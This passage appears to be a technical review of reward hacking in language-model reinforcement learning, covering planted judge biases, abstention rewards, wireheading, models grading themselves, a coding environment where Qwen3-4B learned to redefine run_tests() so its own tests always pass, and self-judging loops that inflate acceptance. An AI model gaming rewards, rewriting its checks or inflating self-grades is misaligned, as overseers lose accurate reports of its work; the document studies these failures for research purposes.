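A judge may also reward phrases that appear nowhere in the rubric. It's hard to study this in ordinary training, because a real judge has many preferences at once and the true quality of an answer is unknown. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built an environment called CHERRL, in which they plant one known bias at a time. The reward is

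reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

where the bonus is 1 if a second judge detects the planted feature and 0 otherwise. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. The features were specific words, blessing phrases, explicit self-praise and a particular output format. The researchers tried each on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

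The policy exploited the planted feature in six of the eight runs. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, defined as the point by which the full reward had diverged from the ordinary score and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Planted feature | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 116 | 91 |
| Blessing phrases | not exploited | 68 |
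| Output format | 301 | not exploited |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |

Neither of the two unexploited features is safe in general, since the policy exploited each one on the other dataset. The researchers suspect that the model did not find them within the run because blessing phrases are too rare in instruction-following answers and the planted format is too rare in medical ones. This explanation would fit the rule that training reinforces only what the model samples, but the researchers did not test it with longer runs.

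When a feature spread also depended on how strongly it was associated with good work. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, the odds that an answer contained self-praise were about half as high among successful answers as among unsuccessful ones, and self-praise was the slowest feature to spread on both datasets. Specific words and blessing phrases had about equal odds of appearing in successful and unsuccessful answers, and they spread early. Training reinforces a phrase that good answers happen to contain along with the answers themselves, so a judge's harmless-looking preference may be the first one that training exploits. This pattern comes from only six runs, so it may not hold generally.

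Self-praise started late but did the most harm. Training with the self-praise bonus left the model worse than no training on both IFBench, a test of instruction following, and HealthBench. On IFBench, the untrained model scored 31.7, the model trained without a bonus 33.3, and the model trained with the self-praise bonus 23.7. On HealthBench, the three scores were 42.8, 47.4 and 36.1.

A feature that is hard to produce spreads slowly even after the model has found it. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the planted format in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. On VerInstruct, the share of answers in that format took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, whether the bonus was worth 0.3, 0.5 or 1. How easy a shortcut is depends on the model as well as on the metric, and a more capable model would probably find the format easier.

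### Payment for abstaining

If a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", a model should always guess. Many developers therefore give some credit for "I don't know". Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right on every question averages 0.4 if it always answers and 0.5 if it never does, so training pushes it towards always saying "I don't know". The partial credit works as intended only if the model has some sense of which questions it can answer. If it could tell exactly which 40% it would get right, it would do better still by answering only those, for an average of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

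In general, let a right answer earn 1, a wrong one w and an abstention a. Answering pays when the chance p of being right satisfies

p > (a − w) / (1 − w)

The common scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *TIAR* (2026) criticises this scheme because the threshold stays the same however hard the questions are.

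Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, measured how two models respond to getting credit for "I don't know". They used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the credit for "I don't know". Before training, Granite-3.3-2B answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 67.5% correctly. The break-even column is calculated with the formula above.

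| Credit for "I don't know" | Break-even accuracy | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite abstained far more often once the break-even point exceeded its accuracy, and with a credit of 0.3 for abstaining, it answered no questions. With the same credit, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of all questions, but its right answers also fell, from 67.5% to 48.0%. The test set had only about 100 questions, but the differences are large.

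Credit for abstaining has no effect if the model never abstains. On open-ended maths problems, Granite initially said "I don't know" in 0.03% of answers, and this fell to 0% after reinforcement learning with a credit of −0.25 for abstaining. When Jha and colleagues first gave it supervised training that included abstentions, it abstained on 81.2% of problems after reinforcement learning with the same credit.

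Abstention is one example of a verdict that earns credit without a check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study another, in which a model has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and this earns r if the input works, which happens with probability p. The answer "correct" earns b without any check. On a buggy program, the false verdict "correct" therefore pays better whenever

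b > p × r

The rule goes back to Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. Across seven conditions with logic puzzles, code and school mathematics, no run that started with p × r above b collapsed into the unchecked answer. In the mathematics condition, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was right 70.1% of the time, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. With any higher penalty, a model with that accuracy scores higher on average by never answering than by always answering.

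The calculation treats p as fixed, but training can raise it. In one logic task, the honest answer initially earned 95% as much reward as the bluff. The share of honest answers fell at first in all four runs, then recovered to 68–85% because the model learned to write proofs that the checker accepted. When the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery of the same initial value, every run collapsed. Honest work can therefore overtake a shortcut with a small advantage if it improves fast enough, but a model that has almost stopped attempting the task has little chance to improve.

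Setting the reward for honest work too high doesn't help either. When p × r was three times b, two code models called only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, because the large reward for finding bugs also encouraged them to report bugs in programs that had none.

In all these calculations, p is the share of answers that the grader accepts. A grader that rejects many correct answers lowers p, so it can teach the model to refuse even if the reward values stay the same. Telling the model the threshold does not reliably prevent this. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites earlier work in which reinforcement learning left models insensitive to a threshold stated in the prompt.

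*Abstain-R1* (2026) deducts 1 point for "I don't know" on solvable questions and nothing for a wrong answer. On unanswerable questions, an abstention earns 0.3, and the full point requires a correct explanation of what information is missing. If a model is right on 40% of the solvable questions, always saying "I don't know" without a useful explanation beats answering everything only when more than about 82% of the training questions are unanswerable. However, the developer must know which questions are solvable, and on those a guess scores higher than admitting ignorance.

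### Scoring empty answers before training

Most of the metrics above would have failed a simple test that needs no training. The developer writes a few answers that deserve no credit and scores them with the exact reward code that training will use.

1. Take a few hundred training questions and prepare fixed answers to all of them, such as an empty string, "I don't know", a pair of empty tags, a template of headings without content, and a long list of generic points.
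2. Score these alongside ordinary answers from the untrained model.
3. Compare the scores question by question as well as on average. GRPO reinforces whatever beats the group's average, so a template that always scores 6 is dangerous even if honest answers average 7, provided that they score 9 on easy questions and 5 on hard ones.
4. Add a suspect phrase, such as a sentence of self-praise, to real answers and see whether the score changes.

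Empty tags would have earned full marks under the format-only reward, and any 20-character string would have earned the maximum under the length target. In the abstention example, giving the same answer every time scores 0.5 against 0.4. A bonus that every answer receives is harmless in GRPO because it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

Judges based on large models also need the test. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a single fixed response, irrelevant to the questions, reached a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, the benchmark Yuan and colleagues had used to measure their self-rewarding model's gains. Developers can also try questions that have no good answer. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, mentions recent benchmarks that test rubrics with adversarial answers to impossible tasks.

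A metric that passes the developer's tests may still fail in training, because the developer can only test shortcuts that someone has thought of. A long list of generic objections would have scored poorly on F1, but the critique model still learned to raise its score by repeating itself.

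## What happens when the model's own stated grade is its reward?

If a model's reward is the grade it states, the model can get the maximum reward by writing the top grade under any answer. To score well on the metrics in the previous section, it at least had to produce an answer with particular features, such as tags, a certain length or a list of points.

### Wireheading and badly specified scores

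An agent is wireheading when it takes over the measurement of its reward and changes the reading. The name comes from a 1954 experiment in which rats with electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats wireheading as one kind of reward hacking. More often, reward hacking exploits a measurement that works as designed but captures the developer's aim poorly. In the format-only example described earlier, the program counted the tags correctly, and the mistake was to reward them.

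Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

r = d(ř)

where ř is the reward that the agent's situation deserves, r is the reward it observes, and d is the effect of any tampering. With an intact sensor, r equals ř. If the agent has set its sensor to report 1 at all times, r is 1 whatever ř may be.

A developer can fix a badly specified score by choosing better criteria, but better criteria don't help if the model assigns its own grade. In that case, the developer has to take grading out of the model's control.

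### Why the top grade is the best policy

An early version of the argument is the "delusion box" of Ring and Orseau, which lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it likes. As *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) recounts, an agent that uses the box gets a reward of 1, and one that doesn't gets some average r below 1. The agent is unsure whether the box exists and gives it probability P. Trying the box is then worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most rP + (1 − P), so the box is certainly the better choice when

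P > 1 / (2 − r)

The agent needs to be about 56% sure of the box if honest work earns 0.2, and about 91% sure if honest work earns 0.9.

Africa and Ting remove the uncertainty about whether tampering will work. In their model, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on what the agent observes, while the developer cares about the true state of the world. They make three assumptions:

1. Manipulation: some action always yields an expected reward of 1, whatever the true state.
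2. Task limit: honest actions yield an expected reward of at most r, which is below 1.
3. Availability: the manipulating action is available in every state.

Their lemma states that manipulation then beats every honest action, however much or little the agent values future reward. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor, which shrinks a reward by γ for each step of delay. An agent that always manipulates earns

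1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

No policy can earn more, since 1 is the highest reward per step. An agent that does one honest action and then behaves as well as possible earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ). Subtracting gives

1/(1 − γ) − r − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − r

which is above zero. With r = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, constant manipulation is worth 10, and starting with one honest action is worth at most 9.2.

The result depends mostly on the manipulation assumption. The task limit is mild, since it holds whenever honest work falls short of full marks, although it fails for a model that gets every sum right. Manipulation also doesn't have to earn exactly 1. If each manipulation carries a penalty of c, the same proof works as long as 1 − c is above r. The worse the model's honest work, the larger the penalty needed to make honesty earn more in a single round. The penalty must exceed 0.8 when honest work earns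 0.2, but only 0.05 when it earns 0.95.

For a model that grades itself, all of this is almost true by definition. Each action consists of an answer and a grade, the reward equals the grade, and the model can write "1" after anything, so the lemma amounts to little more than the fact that 1 is greater than r. We can't use it to infer anything about the quality of the answer, because correct answers and nonsense earn the same reward when both get the top grade. We should expect grades to rise, but whether accuracy falls depends on the training.

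### A limited reward from tampering

The manipulation assumption fails if tampering eventually stops producing reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested such a case with small neural networks rather than language models. The agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world. It also had three artificial needs (to explore, to grasp and to open) that grew over time, and it received reward when they fell. In some runs, the agent could press a button that reset all three needs to zero.

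The reward at each step is the drop in total need, so the drops over an episode can't add up to more than the starting level of 0.75. Reaching the goal gave more reward than that on all 200 layouts Metoyer checked. The best policy pressed the button once or twice and still reached the goal, so the lemma doesn't apply.

Even so, only 2 of 80 runs with the button succeeded, compared with 71 of 80 without it. Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm from which GRPO derives, and counted a run as a success if the agent reached the goal at least 90% of the time late in training. The failed agents were still acting almost at random at the end, so the easy reward had kept them from learning the task rather than led them to settle on an option with a higher reward. Every run succeeded when each press carried a penalty of 0.1, but 17 of 20 failed when the penalty was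 0.01.

Metoyer separates wireheading from "farming", in which an agent repeats a rewarded event in the world, such as dropping a key and picking it up again. Farming became more common as the needs grew faster. In a second grid world, it appeared only briefly, while the button stopped all 20 runs. A developer can't conclude from the reward function alone that a model will do the task, even if doing the task is the policy with the highest reward.

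### The Selfgrade experiment

Africa and Ting tested the uncapped case on two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models did three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, solving single-digit arithmetic problems, and summarising news articles in one sentence. The researchers compared three conditions for each task.

| Condition | Does the model state a grade? | Reward |
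|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside measure of the answer |
| Honest | Yes | Outside measure of the answer |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's stated grade |

Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, both of which request a grade, so any difference between them comes from how the grade affects the reward. Training ran for 500 rounds over 100 examples. In each round, the model wrote one answer and then, except under Control, a grade. Training used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO that compares each reward with a running average of earlier rewards. It updated the model on the answer and grade together, without a separate judging pass by a fixed judge.

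On summarisation, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus average accuracy, was about 0.92 on summarisation and 0.20 on sentiment under Selfgrade. Under Honest, it was still about 0.55 on summarisation but near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

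The comparison with Honest is the most informative because it separates overconfidence from the effect of the reward. Tying the reward to the grade added about 0.37 to inflation on summarisation and at least 0.20 on sentiment, so the gap between the tasks is much smaller than the inflation figures of 0.92 and 0.20 suggest. Part of the 0.37 comes from worse answers. If accuracy under Honest was close to the 0.20 under Control, the average grade under Honest was about 0.75, so Selfgrade raised the grade by about 0.2 and lowered accuracy by about 0.15.

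Africa and Ting suggest that inflation is worst on ambiguous tasks because honest work is likely to earn less there, which makes a guaranteed reward more attractive early on. A simpler explanation for some of the difference is that they scored summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words gets a low score, and even the Control model, trained directly on ROUGE, reached only about 0.20. A model that gives a decent summary 7 out of 10 therefore looks badly overconfident, though a human reader might agree with the grade.

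This problem has less effect on the comparison between Selfgrade and Honest, since both use the same measure. But because of it, an accuracy of 0.05 doesn't mean that one summary in 20 is correct.

The models differed on arithmetic, where the truth is clear. Llama mostly abandoned the tasks under Selfgrade, but Mistral kept an accuracy of about 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting take this as a sign that capable models may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward that add up. That seems doubtful, because under Selfgrade a correct sum earns nothing by itself. It can help only if the model tends to grade its correct sums higher, which stops once it gives every answer the top grade. Mistral may have stayed accurate simply because nothing in the training pushed its accuracy down.

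Losing that link also explains why training doesn't repair the answers later. Once the running average is 0.95, a top grade exceeds it by only 0.05, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the updates become small and no longer carry any information about the task.

It's hard to generalize from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and inflating a number is about the simplest form of tampering. Africa and Ting note that a larger model might resist inflating its grades, or might inflate them more subtly. They also warn, though their experiment doesn't test this, that a model aware of its situation could raise its grades to influence decisions about its own deployment, even if the grades earn no reward.

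### Mixing in the truth

A developer might try to limit the damage by adding the stated grade to a reward for real success. Suppose a fraction w of the reward is the grade and the rest depends on whether the answer is right:

reward = w × grade + (1 − w) × correctness

Mixing gives the model an incentive to do the task, because correct answers now earn more reward. But however small w is, the model still earns the most by giving every answer the top grade, so mixing doesn't make it grade honestly.

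*Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) tested a mixture of environment reward and self-evaluation on agents that work through tasks in several steps, with the agents evaluating their own steps. In one version, the agents also earned a calibration reward when their evaluations matched the outcomes. Without the calibration reward, agents evaluated themselves positively up to 60% of the time and completed fewer tasks than agents trained with it, so the self-evaluations did harm despite the environment reward.

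Rewarding only accurate grades creates a different shortcut. The Brier score, a standard measure for forecasts, penalises a stated confidence c by (c − 1)² if the answer is right and by c² if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. A model that always gives a wrong answer with zero confidence has no penalty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that models trained on the Brier score alone, or on the similar log score, ended with near-zero accuracy. Adding one point for a right answer reverses the ranking in this example. The first model then averages 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36, while the always-wrong model still gets 0.

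### When the model replaces its own tests

In coding, a model can control its grade by controlling the tests. A widely used open environment contains 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution, but it doesn't include the function's code or a statement that the model can change it. Python uses the latest definition of a name, so if the model's code defines its own run_tests(), the environment runs that version instead of the original.

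Code in the right form earned 0.5 points, and passing the tests earned 3 more. Qwen3-4B initially solved about 20% of the training problems, so an honest attempt earned roughly 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1 points on average. Replacing the test with one that always passes earned 3.5.

Before training, the model replaced the tests or tried to in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four or five training steps at 256 answers per step. It still learned to replace them within 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. After 200 steps with none of the researchers' countermeasures, about 79% of its answers to new problems failed the real tests but passed the model's own. About 14% more were correct but also replaced the tests. These figures are averages over three runs.

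The 14% arises because GRPO gives the whole answer the same credit, so a replaced test spreads along with the code around it, even though a correct program gains nothing from the replacement. Deng and colleagues, who used the same loophole in *SimHack*, count such an answer as a hack if its test function accepts a placeholder program that returns 0, rejects a known correct solution, or is weaker than the full set of tests. In some of the original runs, correct answers with replaced tests later gave way to wrong ones. Once the test always passes, correct code gets no extra reward, much as a correct sum gets none under Selfgrade.

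The researchers tested whether the model wrote run_tests() because it misunderstood the prompt and thought it was supposed to. The untrained model almost never wrote the function for this purpose, and the same training without the loophole left the hacking rate near zero. The model also learned to hack with a prompt explaining how the function should report errors, and with another explaining that defining the function would override the model's evaluation.

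These checks make it unlikely that confusion explains the behaviour as a whole, but it may account for some of the 79%. When the prompt explained the function in more detail, the hacking rate reached only about 21%. The researchers ran each of these prompts once, so the difference could also be due to chance.

Deng and colleagues found that hacking took over earlier in runs that put the easy problems first. They suggest this may be because the hard problems then come late in training, and correct answers to hard problems are rare, so they compete less with hacks.

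How realistic the loophole is depends on how carefully developers build their environments. The loophole's designers consider it close to an ordinary mistake, because a developer who loads the tests before running the model's code leaves them open to replacement. Wu and Tang, whose models in *From Rebound to Remedy* could also rewrite their tests, are more cautious. They gave the models write access to make hacking easy to observe, and note that restricting permissions on the tests is generally simpler than their remedy, which intervenes in the model's internal representations. The 79% therefore describes the effect of training once a model can reach its tests, and doesn't estimate how often real systems allow this.

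### When writing tests is part of the job

Blocking access to the tests doesn't help if the developer wants the model to write them. In self-play for coding, one model writes both programs and tests, and each is used to compute part of the other's reward. If a test's reward is the share of programs that pass it, a test that every program passes gets the highest reward. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, 2026) calls this "permissiveness collapse".

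Their alternative rewards tests that separate good programs from bad ones. The model writes 16 programs for a problem, and the researchers measure each program's quality by the share of trusted tests it passes. A test written by the model then gets a reward based on how much its results indicate about that quality. A test that all 16 programs pass gets no reward because it doesn't distinguish between them. A test that the worse programs tend to pass also gets no reward, even though its results are informative.

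With this method, the share of problems Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved on the first attempt rose from 30.2% to 35.9%, averaged over five benchmarks. But the programs' reward also came directly from the trusted tests, so the result doesn't show that a model can improve without them.

*Code-A1* (2026) uses a simpler precaution in its self-play runs. The model sees only the problem when it writes tests, not the program under test, which makes it harder to fit a trivial test to that program. But this also keeps it from aiming a test at a particular flaw in the program.

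Hiding the program also helps because tests can be too lenient even when nothing rewards leniency. According to an earlier study cited in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), tests that language models write after seeing the code tend to copy its faults. Such tests caught 14% of faults, while tests written independently caught 25%, so a program can pass even the independent tests and still be wrong.

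## What happens when the model judges its own answers?

A developer can stop a model from writing itself the top grade by splitting the work into two calls. In the first call, the model answers the question, and in the second, the same model judges whether that answer is right. Nonsense no longer earns full marks automatically, because the second call can reject it. But if the second call has no correct answer to compare with, the model can raise its score either by being right more often or by making its wrong answers look right.

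### Zhou's self-play loop

Zhou tested this arrangement with Qwen3-4B on the GSM8K word problems and found that acceptance rose while accuracy stayed flat. Each iteration had four steps.

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scores each answer from 0 to 1. It sees the question, the final answer and the reasoning that comes with it, but no correct answer. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
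3. When a question has both accepted and rejected answers, one of each forms a training pair, with the accepted answer as the preferred one.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs for at most 96 update steps, and the loop starts again.

Each main run had two iterations, so a few hundred questions were enough to produce the result.

The judge had instructions to grade strictly, solve the problem independently and ignore any instructions hidden in the answer. But Zhou limited the judge's reply to 256 tokens, and the required format put the score before the explanation, so the judge probably gave its score before it had written any working.

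The policy's format similarly put the final answer first and a trace of the reasoning second. If the model writes them in that order, the trace comes too late to help it find the answer, but can still make the answer more convincing.

Zhou measured accuracy on 1,319 test problems that were separate from the training questions. A program compared the policy's final answer to each problem with the correct answer from the dataset. This check was hidden: the correct answers never appeared in a prompt for the policy or the judge, and the results never influenced training.

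| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Gold accuracy | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| False-positive rate | 0.651 | 0.906 |
| Discrimination | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The last two rows add up to the share of right answers that the judge accepted, which was about 0.96 both before and after training. The judge already accepted almost every right answer, so nearly all of the increase in accepted answers came from wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from about 28% before training to about 21% afterwards, hardly better than for answers picked at random.

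The training pairs help explain this. At the rates from before training, about 72% of accepted answers and 97% of rejected answers were wrong. If we ignore differences between questions, both answers were wrong in about 70% of the pairs. Such a pair shows the model which mistake the judge prefers but contains no right answer.

Zhou's control run, which rewarded correct answers instead, showed no inflation, so DPO alone doesn't cause it. But accuracy rose by only about three points even in that run, so self-judging can explain little of the flat accuracy. Wang found a clearer difference with GRPO. Rewarding correct answers raised the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by 5.4 points, while using a judge's reward left it flat.

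### What a self-judge rewards

The acceptance rate p depends on accuracy a, the share t of right answers that the judge accepts, and its false-positive rate f:

p = a·t + (1 − a)·f

Before training, this gives 0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716, as Zhou reports. After training, it gives 0.918 instead of the reported 0.938, so Zhou presumably did not compute all the published rates on exactly the same set of judgements. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

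Subtracting accuracy from the acceptance rate gives the judge-truth gap:

p − a = (1 − a)·f − a·(1 − t)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at 1 − a, when the judge accepts every answer. Self-grading can therefore overstate accuracy by at most 5 points for a model that is right 95% of the time, but by up to 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

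This ceiling follows from the definitions, so no judge could exceed it, although Zhou presents it as a falsifiable prediction. Experiments can only show how close training gets to it. Zhou ran the loop with four sizes of Qwen3 and audited each on 128 test questions. The last column is calculated from the accuracy after training.

| Parameters | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Acceptance after | Gap after | Ceiling |
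|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 0.180 | 0.159 | 0.794 | 0.635 | 0.841 |
| 4 billion | 0.305 | 0.299 | 0.909 | 0.609 | 0.701 |
| 8 billion | 0.320 | 0.331 | 0.951 | 0.620 | 0.669 |
| 14 billion | 0.422 | 0.391 | 0.922 | 0.531 | 0.609 |

The gap reached 76% to 93% of its maximum possible value. The 14-billion-parameter model had the smallest gap, but mainly because it made fewer mistakes for the judge to accept.

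The same formula shows what the judge gives the model an incentive to do. Zhou doesn't make this calculation, but the published rates are enough for it. Rewrite the acceptance rate as

p = f + a·(t − f)

If accuracy rises by ten points and the judge's error rates stay fixed, acceptance rises by a tenth of the discrimination, or 3.1 points before training and 0.6 points after it. If instead wrong answers become more persuasive, so that f, the rate at which the judge accepts them, rises by ten points, acceptance rises by a tenth of the share of wrong answers, or about 8 points both before and after training. The rise in f therefore raises acceptance about two and a half times as much as the rise in accuracy before training, and more than 13 times as much after it.

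In general, a ten-point gain in accuracy pays more than a ten-point gain in persuasion only if

t − f > 1 − a

so the judge's discrimination has to exceed the policy's error rate. A policy that is right 90% of the time needs a judge with a discrimination above 0.1. At Zhou's starting accuracy, the judge would have needed one above 0.79.

The imbalance also reinforces itself. As f rises, discrimination falls, so accuracy is worth even less, while the model can still make its wrong answers more persuasive.

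Ten points of accuracy and ten points of persuasion may not be equally easy to gain, and the calculation doesn't account for this. It probably understates the imbalance in Zhou's experiment, where perfect labels added only three points of accuracy while self-judging raised f by about 25 points.

A related result for GRPO shows how faint the signal for correctness becomes. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

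(t − f) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Zhou used DPO, so the formula doesn't describe those runs directly. With the same rates, however, the difference would be about 0.69 before training and between 0.2 and 0.25 after it. A perfect grader at the same starting accuracy would give about 2.5.

*Rate or Fate?* assumes that the grader's error rates are fixed, so training favours right answers whenever the grader accepts them more often than wrong ones. Zhou's judge accepted right answers more often throughout, yet accuracy did not improve, probably because the policy could raise f, the rate at which the judge accepted wrong answers, by changing which wrong answers it wrote.

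### Two of five Gemma runs did not inflate

Zhou also repeated the loop with Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The five runs differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices during sampling and training. Each audit used 256 test problems.

| Run | Acceptance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.652 → 0.813 | 0.242 → 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.656 → 0.863 | 0.242 → 0.234 |
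| 3 | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.242 → 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.652 → 0.816 | 0.242 → 0.254 |
| 5 | 0.652 → 0.641 | 0.242 → 0.242 |

In runs 1, 2 and 4, the false-positive rate rose from 0.54 to between 0.75 and 0.82. In the other two, neither acceptance nor the false-positive rate rose. All five runs started from the same model and the same judge, so the incentive to persuade was the same. Evidently, a model with that incentive doesn't always learn to persuade in a short run.

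This loop led to hacking in three of five cases, but with so few cases, the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The three inflated runs also produced much longer answers. The share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%. Since the judge accepted more than 81% of answers in these runs, at least a fifth of all answers must have been both unfinished and accepted, if the two rates cover the same answers. The format put the final answer first, so a response could be cut off and still be correct. The extra length went into the trace, which could influence only the judge.

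Developers can use answer length to check for reward hacking without an answer key. In the two clean runs, 12% and 23% of answers hit the length limit, clearly lower shares than in the inflated runs. Five runs are too few to set a reliable threshold, and other models may hack without writing longer answers.

### Inflation without training

A self-judge can mislead a developer even if the model's weights never change. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming tasks. The same model judged the programs, and best-of-n selection picked one at random from those it accepted. Zhou then used unit tests that the judge never saw to check whether the selected program worked.

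When the number of programs to choose from for each problem rose from one to 16, the share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The judge-truth gap, which is the judge's acceptance rate minus this pass rate, grew from 20 to 58.8 percentage points. These figures imply that the acceptance rate rose from about 47% to about 88%.

Most of this climb happens because the more programs the model writes, the more likely it is that the judge accepts at least one, whether or not any of them works. Selection improves the real result only when a problem has both working and faulty programs and the judge is more likely to accept the working ones.

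Selection helped surprisingly little, given that the judge looked useful on single programs. It accepted about 88% of working programs and 45% of faulty ones. Much of this gap probably came from telling easy problems from hard ones. A judge that accepts most programs for an easy problem and rejects most for a hard one can score well on this measure and still be poor at choosing between two programs for the same problem.

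Zhou found similar inflation in competition mathematics. Ministral-3-8B, from the French company Mistral, judged its own answers to 30 problems from AIME 2024, an American contest for school students. After selection from 16 answers per problem, the gap, or apparent overestimate, was 0.348. The checking program couldn't read almost a third of the final answers, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Among complete, readable answers, the gap for a single answer was 0.143 when the prompt asked for strict judging and 0.290 when the same answers were judged under a more lenient prompt.

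An earlier experiment used repeated rewriting instead of selection. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 gave each essay comments and scores from 1 to 10, then rewrote it in response to the comments, and repeated this five times. In a separate set of runs, GPT-4 did both the grading and the rewriting. Three human annotators scored each version by the same written criteria, and no annotator saw two versions from the same sequence.

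GPT-3.5 and the annotators gave the original essays similar scores. Over successive rewrites, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the annotators' scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. On the other criteria, such as depth and style, the annotators' scores levelled off after one rewrite or fell in the last few.

In one published sequence, the first revision mostly reworded the essay sentence by sentence, but its score for details rose from 5 to 8. Two rounds later, the score for details dropped from 9 to 7 even though the model had returned the essay unchanged.

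Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge make the same misjudgements because they are the same model. Their own comparison makes this doubtful as a full explanation. When they asked a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 to score each essay by itself, without the earlier conversation about rewriting it, the scores stayed close to the human ones.

The conversation history seems to have mattered more. The gap between judge and annotators was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it grew when both saw three rounds instead of one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but with 23 essays in each condition, this doesn't establish that the inflation was absent.

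GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but by less, and the human scores for its later essays rose. Zhou's judge saw only a question and an answer, so a shared conversation can't explain its errors. The inflated grades in the two experiments probably have different causes.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a case in which an automatic optimiser changed only a model's prompt. The new prompt made the model begin every explanation with the same boilerplate, packed with terms the judge favoured. The pass rate for explanation quality rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the boilerplate added nothing to the explanations' content.

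### How much depends on suppressed reasoning

The large gap on GSM8K partly reflects Zhou's choice of a format that suppressed reasoning. Qwen3-4B solved about 21% of the test problems in that format, compared with about 93% when it could work through them before answering. The low accuracy left room for a large gap. In self-play with reasoning allowed, the gap was about 0.09. However, the judge's underlying weakness, accepting plausible answers as correct, isn't confined to grade-school mathematics. Zhou also reports it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

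Zhou argues that low accuracy occurs naturally when a model works near the limit of its ability, and that self-judging is riskiest there. The programming experiment partly supports this, because its problems were hard without any special format, the model could reason at length, and selection still increased the gap. But the model wasn't trained on the judge's verdicts, so the experiment can't show what self-play would do to a model that reasons freely.

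Suppressing a model's reasoning also affects its judging differently from giving it a task it can't solve. Qwen3-4B could have solved most of the word problems it judged, and when Zhou made it commit to its own answer first, its false-positive rate fell almost to zero. On a task the model can't solve, the judge doesn't have that ability to draw on. The GSM8K result therefore overstates the danger on easy tasks, but the danger on hard tasks could be greater than it shows. The result also comes from a single-author preprint, so a replication by another group, with the model reasoning normally, would be valuable.

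### When self-judging improved the model

Simonds and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion because their method, also called RLSR (reinforcement learning from self-reward), succeeded on simple integration and, with one of four judging prompts, on Countdown.

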